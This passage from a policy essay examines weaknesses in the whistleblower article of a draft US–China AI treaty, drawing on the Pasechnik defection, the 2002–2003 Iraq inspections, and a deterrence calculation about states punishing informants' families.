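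The draft doesn't promise rewards, because a government might see them as payments to its citizens for betraying their country. Asylum raises a similar objection. An American researcher who fled to China with evidence of a violation would also take a lot of technical knowledge, and a spy could claim to be a whistleblower. The narrow questions that Baker and colleagues propose would reduce the risk during a visit, but not after someone had moved abroad.

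Other parts of the draft treaty could undermine the whistleblower article. Inspecting a suspected site would require consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments, which seems to conflict with its duty to protect whistleblowers' identities. Before reporting a Chinese project, a Chinese researcher would need to know which duty took precedence.

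### When a state can punish the family

All these protections are weaker in a country that can stop people from leaving or punish their relatives. Asylum helps only someone who can reach another country, preferably with their family. Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain about Biopreparat after defecting on a trip to Paris. A government that feared similar defections could keep its AI researchers at home, or let them travel only if their children stayed behind.

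Interviews have the same problem. Scher and Thiergart want them held in neutral locations with guarantees of safety, but the later draft agreement would let a researcher's own government oversee them. The UN Security Council tried the stronger version in Iraq in November 2002, when it gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. The following January the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that everyone his team had asked for an interview in Baghdad had insisted on having an official there or speaking at a government office. They may have been frightened, but the inspectors couldn't tell from the refusals whether they had much to reveal, and Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons.

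Routine visits would hide who had talked to inspectors, but how the inspectors respond to a report might still reveal who made it. In the earlier example of intimidation, an employee would accept an expected loss of up to 10 to report wrongdoing. Suppose a state can threaten a punishment worth 1,000 by imprisoning the employee's relatives, and inflicts it whenever an inspection follows. The employee will report only if doing so raises the chance of an inspection by less than one percentage point, which would make the report almost useless for triggering inspections. Inspectors could instead use it to decide where to look for other evidence and act only once they had found some, but a dangerous project could make a lot of progress in the meantime.

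The threat of sanctions might deter a government from openly punishing a whistleblower, but the government could still arrest the person on an unrelated charge. Other countries would then have to prove the real motive, and they might not want to risk the whole agreement over one researcher. A more open country would also be at a disadvantage, because its staff could report violations more safely, so inspectors would probably hear more about its cheating than about its rival's.

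The safest insider to report a secret project in a repressive state may be someone who works for a foreign supplier. A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips, memory and manufacturing machines that AI needs, and their staff might notice an order that made no sense. They and their families would be beyond the reach of the government they were reporting. But they would know only what the project had bought, and China is developing its own suppliers.
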